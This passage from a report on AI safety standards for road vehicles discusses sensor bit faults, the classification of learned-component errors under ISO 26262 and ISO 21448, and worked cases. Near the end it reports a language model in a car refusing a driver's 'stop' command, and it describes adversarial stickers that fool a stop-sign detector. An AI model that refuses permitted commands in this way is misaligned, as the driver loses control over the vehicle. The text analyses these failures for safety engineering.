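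Bits 11 and 12 show why some faults appeared only during part of the cycle. A scaled reading of 0.8 has a 1 in bit 11 and a 0 in bit 12, so fixing bit 11 at 1 changes nothing, but fixing bit 12 at 1 doubles the reading to 1.6. A reading of 0.4 has a 0 in bit 11 and a 1 in bit 12, so fixing bit 11 at 1 quadruples the reading to 1.6, and fixing bit 12 at 1 changes nothing. A reading of 1.6 is far above the range the network was trained on.

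As the battery discharges, its scaled voltage falls below 0.5. A stuck-at-1 fault in bit 11 of the voltage therefore caused significant errors only below about 44% charge, and a short test with a full battery would miss it. For the current, the largest effect came from bit 12 above about 73% charge, and for the temperature, from bit 12 below about 33%.

A large error in the data did not always cause a large error in the estimate. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other two inputs, but the temperature errors changed the predictions least. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that the network weights its inputs differently, which makes its behaviour hard to predict from the data alone.

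The researchers put all the faults into the data before it reached the model. The model's weights and the processor stayed intact, so the results show how a working model responds to a faulty signal. Qutub and colleagues, by contrast, changed bits inside the network. If a damaged sensor circuit causes the stuck bit, that bit is a random hardware fault under ISO 26262. The size of the network's response is a matter of robustness, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

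The study leaves some gaps in the safety argument for this battery. Its error measures don't distinguish underestimates, which are dangerous, from overestimates. The training data consist of six mixed discharge cycles, although overcharging happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues reply that an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge could still be wrong when charging begins.

They conclude that the monitor needs to detect faults like these, but leave testing it to future work. The test would have to include the monitor's own inputs. If the monitor receives the voltage through the same faulty signal as the network, the fault could cause errors in both, so a separate voltage measurement would make the design more convincing.

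### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report for industry in general that builds mainly on IEC 61508. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several of its ideas to road vehicles. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report includes an example scheme for classifying AI by technology and by use.

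Class I technology is AI that developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods, such as further verification, that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such set of methods is known yet.

The usage levels describe the role of the AI:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
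| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but cannot make automated decisions; for example, diagnosis |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only during development, with no automated decisions |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
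| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of sufficient separation |

Class I needs no new standard because existing ones already specify the properties the technology must have and the methods for achieving them. One example is a C++ library that carries out a network's calculations. Reviewers can check it systematically like other software, even though it is part of an AI system. The deep-learning model that runs on this library is more likely to belong to Class II or III, so a single detector can contain elements of different classes. ISO is referring to Class I when it says that ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology.

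A learned model may also be easier to justify when scientists understand the relationship it represents. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a known relationship between the main parameters can lead to a transparent and sufficiently complete model, which can be shown to meet functional safety requirements. No such relationship is available for a stop sign in a camera image.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't explicitly use these classes and levels, but ISO says the document's guidance corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C. Consistent with this, the document has no specific guidance on AI-based development tools, which belong to levels B1 and B2. The stop-sign detector is at level A1. The battery estimator would also be at A1 if the monitor handles only some of its failures. If the monitor could block every dangerous estimate, the estimator might move to level C, because its errors would affect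 only how often the monitor intervened. In the example scheme, AI may keep learning during operation only at level D.

The classes are separate from the categories of cause. A single Class II detector can be affected by a flipped bit, a coding mistake and poor performance in rain. TR 5469 distinguishes only between random hardware faults and systematic faults, and extends the measures against systematic failures to suit AI. It mentions performance limitations in a note that refers to ISO 21448, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 gives functional insufficiencies much more prominence.

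### The state of the documents in October 2026

TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC plan to follow it with a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. They registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a project on 6 May 2024. According to the German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 is to contain requirements for use alongside each sector's functional safety standards. Part 2 is to contain guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is to give examples, was at the committee-draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The catalogues list all three parts as unpublished projects.

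ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating systems at automation levels 3 and 4, at which the car drives itself under defined conditions. Its informative Annex B, about 17 pages long, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. ISO published the document on 29 April 2025 and marked it for revision on 1 December. A working group has since drafted a second edition, which ISO says will replace the first.

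ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned proposals for two successors that would also have been Publicly Available Specifications and is now preparing a series of full International Standards. It registered the first two parts as projects on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods, such as machine learning. Registration comes early in the process, so developers will have to work with the 2024 document for some time. A technical report on its use, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June 2026.

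The 2024 scope lists three kinds of error, but the scopes of the two new parts refer only to undesired behaviour "due to AI errors". The committee could still distinguish the three kinds in the definitions of Part 1.

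## Whether a functional insufficiency is a kind of systematic fault

If functional insufficiencies are only systematic faults, a standard loses little by referring simply to "AI errors". In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) concedes that one "could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but distinguishes the two because they call for different measures. This is a practical reason, and it doesn't settle whether the two differ in kind.

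### The argument for identity

The argument has three premises:

1. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause, and only a change to the design, the production process or something similar can eliminate it.
2. A detector with fixed weights gives the same wrong output whenever it receives the same image.
3. Only retraining the detector, or redesigning the function around it, stops that output.

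It follows that whatever makes the detector miss a stop sign in heavy rain is a systematic fault, just like the swapped colour channels.

Salay and colleagues lend this some support by concluding that the existing failure analyses of ISO 26262 also apply to learned components. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) places a network's insufficiency at the same point in the causal chain where Avižienis and colleagues place the dormant fault. But a flipped bit can occupy that point too, and it isn't systematic, so the position doesn't show that an insufficiency is a systematic fault.

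Some researchers deny that the cause is deterministic. *VEDLIoT* (2022), a paper on efficient deep learning for connected devices, argues that because deep learning is probabilistic, standards derived from IEC 61508 are wrong to assume that software has only systematic faults. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* likewise calls all machine-learning models stochastic and therefore subject to random errors.

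Training does involve chance, for example in the order of the images, but the finished detector does not. The *White Paper* itself describes random errors as different values from repeated measurements of the same quantity, and a detector with frozen weights returns the same boxes each time it processes the same image. (Parallel processors sometimes add numbers in a different order, which can alter the last digits of a score.) What varies is the image. Let B(w) be the set of images on which a detector with weights w is wrong, and let X be the image that the car happens to meet:

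B(w) = {x : f(x; w) is wrong}

p = P(X ∈ B(w))

A particle strike changes the weights w at an unpredictable moment. Heavy rain leaves w unchanged, and the only randomness is in the input X. The component therefore misses signs with some probability p even though the cause is deterministic, and p rises if the same car moves to a rainier city.

### A fault needs something to depart from

Nobody can fully specify what a stop sign looks like, so one can object that the detector's output on a rainy image doesn't depart from any design intent and therefore isn't malfunctioning behaviour under ISO 26262.

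However, even an incomplete specification can be enough to make the missed stop sign an error. "Report any stop sign within 80 metres" does so without describing a sign in pixels. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes the same point about pedestrians, noting that the intended behaviour is certainly not to misdetect them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* adopts a definition from software engineering under which a system also fails if it cannot perform "within specified limits", and 80 metres is such a limit. It also warns that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards, so an argument that works with one set of definitions may not work with another.

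This reply covers performance insufficiencies but is much weaker for gaps in the specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of potholes. If the description of the function doesn't require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, an analysis under ISO 26262 finds no malfunctioning behaviour, so engineers derive no safety requirement. A car that drives too fast over potholes is doing what its designers intended. One can still call the omission systematic, since it has a definite cause and a change to the documents would remove it. But ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and anyone who counts the omission as a fault has to give up that assumption.

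### The same image hardly ever returns

Even a parked camera produces slightly different pixel values from one frame to the next. In traffic, the detector almost never receives the same image twice, so its determinism may seem irrelevant. It might detect a sign in one frame, miss it in the next and then detect it again, much as if it failed at random.

Some systematic faults appear only irregularly, though, such as race conditions in ordinary software. Engineers can also recreate the exact input by replaying a recording.

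The comparison leaves out a difference in how well the set B(w) can be described. For the colour swap, an engineer can describe it fairly well as the images in which the detector needs red to recognise the sign. Nobody can give such a description for rain, because the detector misses the sign in some rainy images and finds it in others that look much the same. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* illustrates the problem with a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within 1 metre. Intensive tests will always turn up violations of this requirement. Developers can make them rarer, but they can never be certain that the detector will meet it in a new combination of conditions. Since they can't list the members of B(w), they have to estimate p, and the software part of ISO 26262 gives them no way to use such an estimate.

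### Retraining can move errors

The definition of a systematic failure refers to eliminating its cause, and retraining may not do that. Suppose a detector misses 200 signs in 10,000 test images. After retraining with more rainy images, it detects 120 of those 200 but misses 30 signs that it used to detect. The miss rate falls from 2.0% to 1.1%, but 30 of the 110 remaining errors are new. Retraining also cannot recover a sign that rain has completely hidden. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", partly because images can be ambiguous.

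The definition, taken literally, survives this objection because it requires only that the cause can't be eliminated without a design change, not that any particular change will eliminate it. Programmers also introduce new faults when they repair old ones. A design change also doesn't have to alter the weights. The traffic-jam system used as an example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* doesn't operate in rain and prompts the driver to take over, so its detector doesn't have to handle rainy images.

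Restricting the car to dry conditions requires some way to detect rain. The National Academies point out that a learned component that checks whether the car is within its intended conditions will itself make errors, so the restriction reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

A performance insufficiency therefore fits the wording of the definition of a systematic failure, but not the treatment ISO 26262 prescribes, which is for developers to correct every software error they know about. Classifying it as a systematic failure is sound, but doing so gives the developers of a stop-sign detector very little guidance.

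### ISO's practical reason for two categories

The measures in ISO 21448 include injecting potential triggering conditions, driving test vehicles over long periods and monitoring incidents after release. The National Academies describe another kind of measure, which has no equivalent in repairing a coding fault. If the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer until the system can. Slowing down makes the uncertainty less dangerous while it lasts.

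Functional insufficiencies could need different measures from other systematic faults and still be systematic faults. ISO 26262 already prescribes one set of measures for systematic faults in hardware and another for those in software. ISO could have added a third set for learned components to the same standard. Its decision to write a separate standard can be justified only by the results.

One benefit of ISO 21448 is that it covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves to ordinary quality management (QM). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), which argues for combining the two kinds of analysis, claims that some hazards with low ratings under ISO 21448 have no counterpart in functional safety. This is too broad, because ISO 26262 can assign an ASIL even to hazards that cause only light injuries if the situation is common and hard to control.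 But the claim does hold for some hazards, such as a lane-keeping system that drifts gently out of its lane. This usually receives only a QM rating because the driver can easily correct it, so ISO 26262 requires no further safety measures.

The boundary between the two standards isn't always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by root cause and still finds some that could fall under either standard, depending on the analysis.

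### BMW's single framework

The most detailed objection to having two separate standards comes from engineers who had to use both. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors, describes the methods behind a system that drives a BMW in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away. The engineers accept that faults and performance problems need different measures, but they argue that most of the development work is the same for both and that keeping the documents of two parallel frameworks consistent takes extra effort. Where the standards overlap, teams duplicate work, and in the transitional areas nobody may feel responsible.

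Werling and colleagues also report that, when the sensors are noisy, they could not determine how to validate the safety concepts required by ISO 26262 with only the measures in that standard. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a risk limit for the vehicle into performance targets for its components, but in their view it is vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't help because it assumes the breakdown has already been done.

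They see no such difficulty with systems that a driver supervises. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limiter developed to ASIL D can prevent violent steering without perceiving the road. The driver handles the gentle departures, and field tests can show that these are rare enough, for example one in 1,000 hours. Without an attentive driver, the same perception and control components must meet strict requirements for both faults and performance.

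The framework begins with one hazard analysis that ignores causes. A bit flip, a programming mistake and a misclassified object can all make the car brake needlessly, so the analysis considers only the braking. Engineers then write one safety concept for the whole system. Wherever they expect a component to fall short of a requirement, they define a random variable for the shortfall, such as the distance at which a sensor first detects an obstacle. Finally, they simulate how these shortfalls combine and compare the resulting risk with a limit.

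One example concerns a car that has stopped partly in the lane. The vehicle in front steers around it, and the automated car has to react. The rate of injuries is:

λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λ_s is how often the situation arises, p_b the probability that the car doesn't react properly, p_c the probability that a collision follows and p_i the probability that the collision causes the injury in question. Werling and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. If the situation arises once in 50 hours, a failure to react always leads to a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal, a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour allows p_b to be at most:

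p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Showing this directly would take about two million successful trials. The design therefore uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), each with its own neural network, and brakes if at least two of the three request it. If their miss probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the misses are independent, the system fails with probability:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

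With independent misses of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000. Independence is doubtful, since radar and lidar both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background. For each hazardous scenario, Werling and colleagues therefore build a Bayesian network, a model of which quantities influence which others, and draw random cases from it.

For the blocked lane, 100,000 such cases gave 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the example's total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for human drivers. In the simulation, the automated car's speed had the largest effect on the risk. The obstructing car was there because traffic in the next lane had stopped, so the engineers limited how much faster the automated car may drive than traffic in that lane. This reduced the risk to the permitted level without changing the detectors' weights.

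### What the framework costs

The unification is only partial, because the simulation covers performance insufficiencies but not coding faults, for which developers still follow ISO 26262 according to the ASIL. Werling and colleagues thus give up the parallel analyses but still distinguish faults from insufficiencies when they choose the measures.

The method needs a lot of data. Fleet records show how often each situation arises, but they come from older sensors, so the manufacturer also needs test vehicles with the new sensors. Rare situations require staged experiments. The hazard analysis may also miss some dangerous scenarios.

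ISO 26262 lets developers split a requirement between elements of lower ASIL only if each element meets the requirement by itself. A camera with an acknowledged miss rate doesn't, so the three sensor channels have to keep the full ASIL of the original requirement, even though the voting protects the car against a fault in any one of them.

A second conflict concerns the tolerable risk. BMW requires the system to cause fewer total injuries, across all hazards, than human drivers do in the same conditions. ISO 26262 builds into its ASIL table a tolerable risk that is the same for every hazard and operating area. Werling and colleagues propose that a revised or new standard should link each ASIL to a failure probability, as IEC 61508 does for its own levels, and let developers set the risk criterion separately.

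One advantage of the framework is that it has supported a product that regulators approved. But BMW employs one of its authors, and their statement that the cars are performing within expected norms includes no figures. Outsiders can't compare the predicted injury rates with the actual rates.

### A wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen think the problem starts with what the standards count as a danger. Some of the incidents they collected fit ISO's categories well, such as one in which a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the rear half and drove into it. Other incidents don't fit. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, some of them because a car had stopped when it couldn't determine how to proceed. Such a car may be doing what its designers intended and injures nobody directly, but it can delay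 a fire engine.

They propose to define safety as meeting a set of constraints. Losses would include property damage and negative effects on society as well as injuries. A safety case would have to show that the system meets every constraint that stakeholders impose, including the absence of unreasonable risk. If automated cars halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, many people would reject the trade even though the net risk had fallen. Similarly, a car that rolls through stop signs would break the law even if a study showed that this prevents rear-end collisions.

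Under this definition, an engineer can establish that the car broke a constraint without first deciding whether the cause was a fault or an insufficiency. Koopman and Widen also doubt ISO 21448's assumption that developers can find enough of the dangerous scenarios before release. If the road contains a very large number of hazards, each extremely rare, a substantial risk may remain however long developers search. They therefore want the definition of safety engineering to cover the vehicle's whole life.

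The drawback is a much less definite task. Koopman and Widen admit that designers can't foresee every effect on society, or court rulings that don't exist yet, and they offer their definitions as the start of a discussion. The definitions don't help anyone estimate how often a detector misses a sign. However, Koopman and Widen also warn that companies trying to save money on compliance will choose the cheapest reading of a definition. If ISO leaves it open whether an insufficiency is a fault, a developer will probably choose the easier label.

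### Starting from behaviour

In *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues agree with BMW's engineers that the first analysis should leave the cause open. They say engineers should first state what the vehicle must and must not do, then apply the failure models of ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. The group includes university researchers and engineers from vehicle and chip manufacturers.

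In their example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. Applying ISO 21448 next shows that nobody specified hidden areas where people might be standing. That gap would exist whether the developers wrote the planning software by hand or trained a network to do the planning. If they use a network, the gap also leads to a requirement that the data set contain labelled hidden areas.

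Nolte and colleagues use such cases to argue that much of the difficulty blamed on AI comes from the open world in which the car operates. They attribute some problems specifically to learned components: engineers can't follow the calculation, small changes to the input can change the output considerably, and the argument for safety depends on the contents of a data set. Their argument supports ISO's decision to define functional insufficiencies without reference to machine learning. But the case study is hypothetical and omits the risk ratings, and they acknowledge that the link between vehicle safety targets and network performance measures still needs research. The BMW framework develops that link further.

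### Residual errors and the assessor's demands

Suppose a detector misses 20 of 10,000 stop signs in its final test. If each miss counts as a software fault under ISO 26262, the developers must correct all 20. Retraining will probably cause a few new misses, so they may never finish, and the standard would in effect prohibit the detector.

ISO 21448 allows developers to stop reducing errors once the risk to people is within an acceptance criterion, even if some errors remain. The criterion can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour or accidents per kilometre. Czarnecki and Kuwajima set an upper bound on the probability of a collision caused by interrupted braking and divide it into bounds on how often such interruptions may occur in different circumstances.

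Accepting a certain rate of misses can also leave correctable mistakes undetected. If 12 of the 20 misses come from a script that mirrored the training images without mirroring their labels, the overall rate could be acceptable even though the fault can be found and corrected. An assessor should therefore ask for the misses to be investigated before accepting the rate. For the 12, the assessor can demand the corrected script, a review of it and test results from the retrained network. For the other eight, the evidence has to include the acceptance criterion, a reason to believe the test images represent the conditions of use, and a plan for monitoring the cars on the road.

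Treating the remaining misses as random failures would mean collecting the wrong evidence. Werling and colleagues point out that, unlike random hardware failures, performance shortfalls depend on the weather and on the movements of other road users. A single hourly failure rate, like the one used for a memory chip, could look acceptable on average even if the detector missed most signs in heavy rain.

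A regulator may not need to decide whether a functional insufficiency is a systematic fault. Koopman and Widen explain that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can treat a pattern of losses as a safety defect. They cite at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which caused 15 injuries and one death. The crashes ended in a recall, although nobody had identified a specific, reproducible defect in the cars' behaviour. A manufacturer whose detector meets its agreed error rate could also face a recall if the remaining errors cause a similar cluster of crashes.

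## Cases that are hard to classify

A developer has to identify the kind of error that caused a failure, but some failures don't fit neatly into any category. For each case below, the developer has to work out what the root cause is, which category the standards suggest, and what evidence is needed as a result.

### Mislabelled training images

Suppose a second team of annotators checks 1,000 randomly chosen stop-sign labels and finds 15 wrong. The error rate in the whole data set is then probably between 0.8% and 2.5%. This rate alone is a poor guide to how the network will perform, because the effect of the errors also depends on which signs are mislabelled. If the 15 errors are spread across all kinds of sign, training will largely average them out. But if they all concern signs partly hidden by leaves, and the sample contains only 30 such signs, the network has learned from data in which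 about half of them are labelled as background.

The cause may be a faulty script, like the one that mirrored images without their boxes. This is a systematic fault, and the developers correct the script and retrain the network. The labelling instructions may also have failed to mention half-hidden signs. In that case the annotators followed their instructions, and the gap is an insufficiency of specification in the data requirements. Either way, the network has a low detection rate for half-hidden signs, which is a performance insufficiency if it can send the car through a junction. A single missed sign can therefore involve two categories, one for the original cause and one for the resulting weakness in the network.

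ISO/PAS 8800 describes a life cycle for data sets, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. According to the summary in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, developers should be able to trace each AI safety requirement to its data requirements and back. For the hidden signs, the evidence would include the corrected script or instructions, a new sample of labels and the detection rate after retraining. Somebody outside the original labelling process should label the test images. Otherwise the test set may contain the same mistake, and a missed sign will count as a correct answer.

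### An object class that nobody listed

Suppose the developers' requirements and data both omit the folding stop arm on American school buses. The table shows how this case differs from related ones.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| In the requirements | Any remaining misses are a performance insufficiency | The data do not meet their requirements, which is a systematic error in development |
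| Not in the requirements | The detector may find stop arms, but no test checks it | Insufficiency of specification |

Tracing requirements to data exposes the mismatch in the top right corner, but it can't expose a class that is missing from both the requirements and the data, because there is nothing to trace. Testing doesn't expose the missing class either if the developers build the test set from the same list of classes. A detector that finds 99.9% of the signs in that test could still miss every stop arm on the road.

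The evidence therefore has to come from outside the project. Developers can read the traffic code of every state in which the car will drive, send test vehicles there and study incident reports. Since traffic codes are public, one could also call the missing class a systematic fault, caused by a procedure for writing requirements that doesn't include reading them. Under either label, the first step is to add the class. The developers then have an ordinary detection problem and can measure the miss rate.

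### Accuracy lost in one class after quantisation

A detector finds 94% of people in wheelchairs before its developers convert its weights to 8-bit integers and 81% afterwards, while its detection rates for other classes hardly change. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the objects in the test set, the overall detection rate falls by only 0.13 percentage points. The network would therefore pass a release rule that tolerates an overall loss of half a percentage point, and it would be used in the car.

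Rounding can do this because it shifts many scores slightly, and some classes score closer to the threshold than others. If the threshold is 0.50 and rounding lowers both scores by 0.03, a stop sign that scored 0.90 is still detected, but a wheelchair user who scored 0.52 is not.

The developers can find the root cause by simulating the specified rounding on a workstation and comparing each layer's output with that from the car's computer. If the two differ substantially, for example because the export program attached the wrong scale to a layer, the program has a systematic fault. If they match, the program did what its designers intended, and the loss comes from storing these weights in eight bits. This is a limit of technical capability and so a performance insufficiency. The release rule was also inadequate because it considered only the average.

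The developers need results for each class from the quantised network running on the car's own hardware, because customers will not be using the original network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives an example of a suitable requirement for a different component, whose accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads. A similar limit on the loss of accuracy in each object class would have stopped the release. The developers could then store the most sensitive layers in 16 bits, or retrain the network with the rounding included.

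### A cracked lens that lets in condensation

A stone cracks the lens of the front camera. The detector still works on dry days, but on a damp morning moisture gets in through the crack and scatters the light, and the car misses a stop sign.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* is a November 2026 taxonomy by researchers at the Politecnico di Milano. It sorts the problems of cameras, radars and lidars by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which combine several causes. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental faults fall under ISO 21448. A broken lens with condensation is a synergistic fault and falls on the boundary between the two standards. The researchers call this mapping to the standards indicative. They use "fault" more broadly than ISO does and leave out errors of the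 network that later interprets the image.

Neither standard's definitions cover a cracked lens combined with damp air. Under ISO 26262, a dual-point fault does harm only in combination with a second fault, and damp air isn't a fault. Under ISO 21448, a multiple-point insufficiency does harm only in combination with a functional insufficiency in another element, and a crack isn't a functional insufficiency. The hardware team might conclude that the crack is harmless because the detector copes with it, while the team working on ISO 21448 might conclude that condensation is harmless because an intact lens keeps it out.

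The chance of the combination is also easy to underestimate, because a crack lets moisture in. Suppose lenses crack at a rate of 500 FIT and nobody repairs them. Averaged over a life of 9,500 hours, about 0.24% of cars have a cracked lens. If intact cameras mist over during 2% of driving hours, multiplying the two figures predicts a lens that is both cracked and misted for one hour in about 21,000. If cracked cameras mist over during 20% of their driving hours, the true figure is one hour in about 2,100.

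The manufacturer therefore needs the failure rate of the lens, the share of cracks that the car detects, and tests of the detector on images with both the crack and the moisture. The taxonomy comes with free software that produces such images. Its 94 routines, 41 of them for cameras, each alter recorded sensor data to imitate a fault. For the broken lens with condensation, the crack keeps its shape while the effects of the moisture change from frame to frame.

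The researchers haven't calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, and they warn against reading the results as quantitative safety figures. They created the combinations from single faults, without field data on how often these occur. A manufacturer could use the routines to show that a detector is vulnerable to a misted crack, but would still need real damaged cameras to estimate the risk.

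Adding a second sensor may help less than expected, because combined faults can reportedly look like ordinary clutter in the scene, and a monitor designed for single faults may miss them.

Camera alignment that drifts with age is another mixed case, which the researchers say may fall under either standard. One way to decide is to check whether the camera is still within its specified tolerance. If it isn't, it has a fault. If it is but the detector performs poorly, either the tolerance is too generous or the detector is too sensitive to misalignment, and both are functional insufficiencies.

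### A sticker placed to fool the classifier

Suppose a few stickers on a stop sign cause the network to classify it as a speed-limit sign. Dirt could expose the same performance insufficiency, but if somebody designed the stickers to fool the network, the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 also applies. A sign with dirt on it and one with such stickers might look almost identical, so how the failure is categorized depends partly on whether somebody intended it.

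The attacker's intention also changes the evidence that developers can use. For dirt, they can estimate how often the car meets dirty signs and how often the detector misses them. An attacker, however, searches for an image that the network gets wrong and then puts it on the road. A detector that fails on one image in a million in normal traffic may fail almost every time on a sign prepared this way. Attackers can also copy a successful design, so many cars could fail in the same way within a week.

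A miss rate measured in traffic therefore can't show how well the detector resists attacks. Security engineers rate an attack by how serious its consequences would be and how feasible it is, considering the time, skill, knowledge and equipment it requires. For the stop sign, they need testers who try to fool the detector, preferably with access to its weights. Even if these testers fail, a better-funded attacker may succeed.

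A map that marks the stop sign helps against both dirt and an attacker's stickers. The manufacturer still has to justify the map separately for each case, because an attacker might also tamper with the map.

### A language model that takes spoken commands

A driver can say anything to a car's language model, so nobody can list every possible input. This hardly matters for safety if the model only answers questions about restaurants, but researchers have built systems in which the model helps control the car. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines one such system, the open-source project Talk2Drive. One program transcribes the driver's speech, and a language model uses the transcript to select a command script for the vehicle.

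The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models. The commands covered motorways, junctions and parking. The table gives each model's delay from speech to command and how often it chose the same script as a simple set of keyword rules.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
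| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s | 63% |

At 15 metres per second, a car travels 27 metres in 1.8 seconds and more than 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the keyword rules is a poor measure of correctness. For "Please speed up", the rules select a lane change to the left, and all four models did the same.

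The system's errors have different causes. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it couldn't assist with the request. In another test, the transcription program returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a left lane change. All four models have newer successors. The researchers present these results as proof that such failures can happen, but 30 commands are far too few to show how often they do.

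The delay is the easiest to classify. Feakins and colleagues treat it under ISO 21448, where it counts as a performance insufficiency. The evidence is a distribution of delays that includes the worst ones. Acting on an empty transcript looks more like a systematic fault if the design called for the car to do nothing in this case. A programmer can add a check for empty transcripts in one line and test it completely. If nobody thought of empty transcripts, it is an insufficiency of specification, and the remedy is the same.

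The refusal is harder to classify. Feakins and colleagues regard it as a problem of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". A model that refuses too readily may be only a nuisance in an office but dangerous when a car is at a junction. AI companies train such models for general use, without the carmaker's safety requirements. The refusal is therefore a functional insufficiency from the carmaker's point of view, but the carmaker usually can't inspect the training that produced it.

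ISO/PAS 8800 suggests five measures for value alignment: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. Carmakers can run the tests themselves. Reward modelling means training the model further on people's judgements of its answers. This takes a lot of resources, and the AI company generally does it. Value specification could be a written instruction to the model about how to behave, but developers have yet to show that such instructions work in safety-critical uses. Feakins and colleagues tried to build a safety argument from the available measures and found it incomplete, partly because they couldn't say how a safety monitor would operate.

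A monitor would probably be better at preventing wrong actions than at supplying missing ones. Ordinary code can block a lane change when another car is alongside, whatever the driver said. But if the model refuses a command to stop, the monitor has no action to block. A carmaker could handle "stop" with a keyword rule or a button that bypasses the model. That design would be much easier to justify than a claim that the model never refuses.

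Stop-sign detectors also have more possible inputs than anyone can list, but a person can usually tell whether an image contains a stop sign, so a test can count the errors. For the command "The front vehicle is weird", three models changed to the right lane and GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed. Which response is correct depends on what the driver meant, and perhaps on what the vehicle in front does next.

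### A perception component rated QM

The questions of cause and evidence may never come up if engineers have already rated a component QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a February 2026 paper by engineers at Qualcomm, argues that a QM rating can hide hazards. Its example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. A learned perception component helps determine whether the car is on such a motorway.

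Suppose the car is on an ordinary road that runs close to the motorway and looks similar. The component wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the function offers to take over, and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

The engineers rated the severity S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), the exposure E2 (low probability) and the controllability C2 (normally controllable). Under ISO 26262 this combination gives QM. They reasoned that the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is allowed. But a driver may reasonably take the offer as a sign that the road is suitable.

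ISO 21448 still requires the engineers to assess the remaining risk, because both severity and controllability are above zero. The QM rating also depends on the exposure estimate, since the same hazard would have received ASIL A with an exposure of E3.

The root cause in the example is a learning problem, so it counts as a performance insufficiency. The evidence would be a measured rate of false offers, compared with an acceptance criterion. In this worked analysis, the Qualcomm engineers assume that the risk exceeds the criterion. The analysis shows how a component rated QM could contribute to a collision, but gives no evidence that one has.

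They then derive requirements for the component. It should combine satellite positioning, camera and radar. If its confidence falls below 0.80, it should alert the driver and slow the car within a tenth of a second. It should also be right at least 99% of the time and make at most one false classification in ten hours. If each of its five outputs per second counts as a classification, the second limit is 1,800 times stricter than the first. The engineers offer the list as a proof of concept, and a real project would have to settle details such as what counts as a classification before testing.

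### A road layout that changed after release

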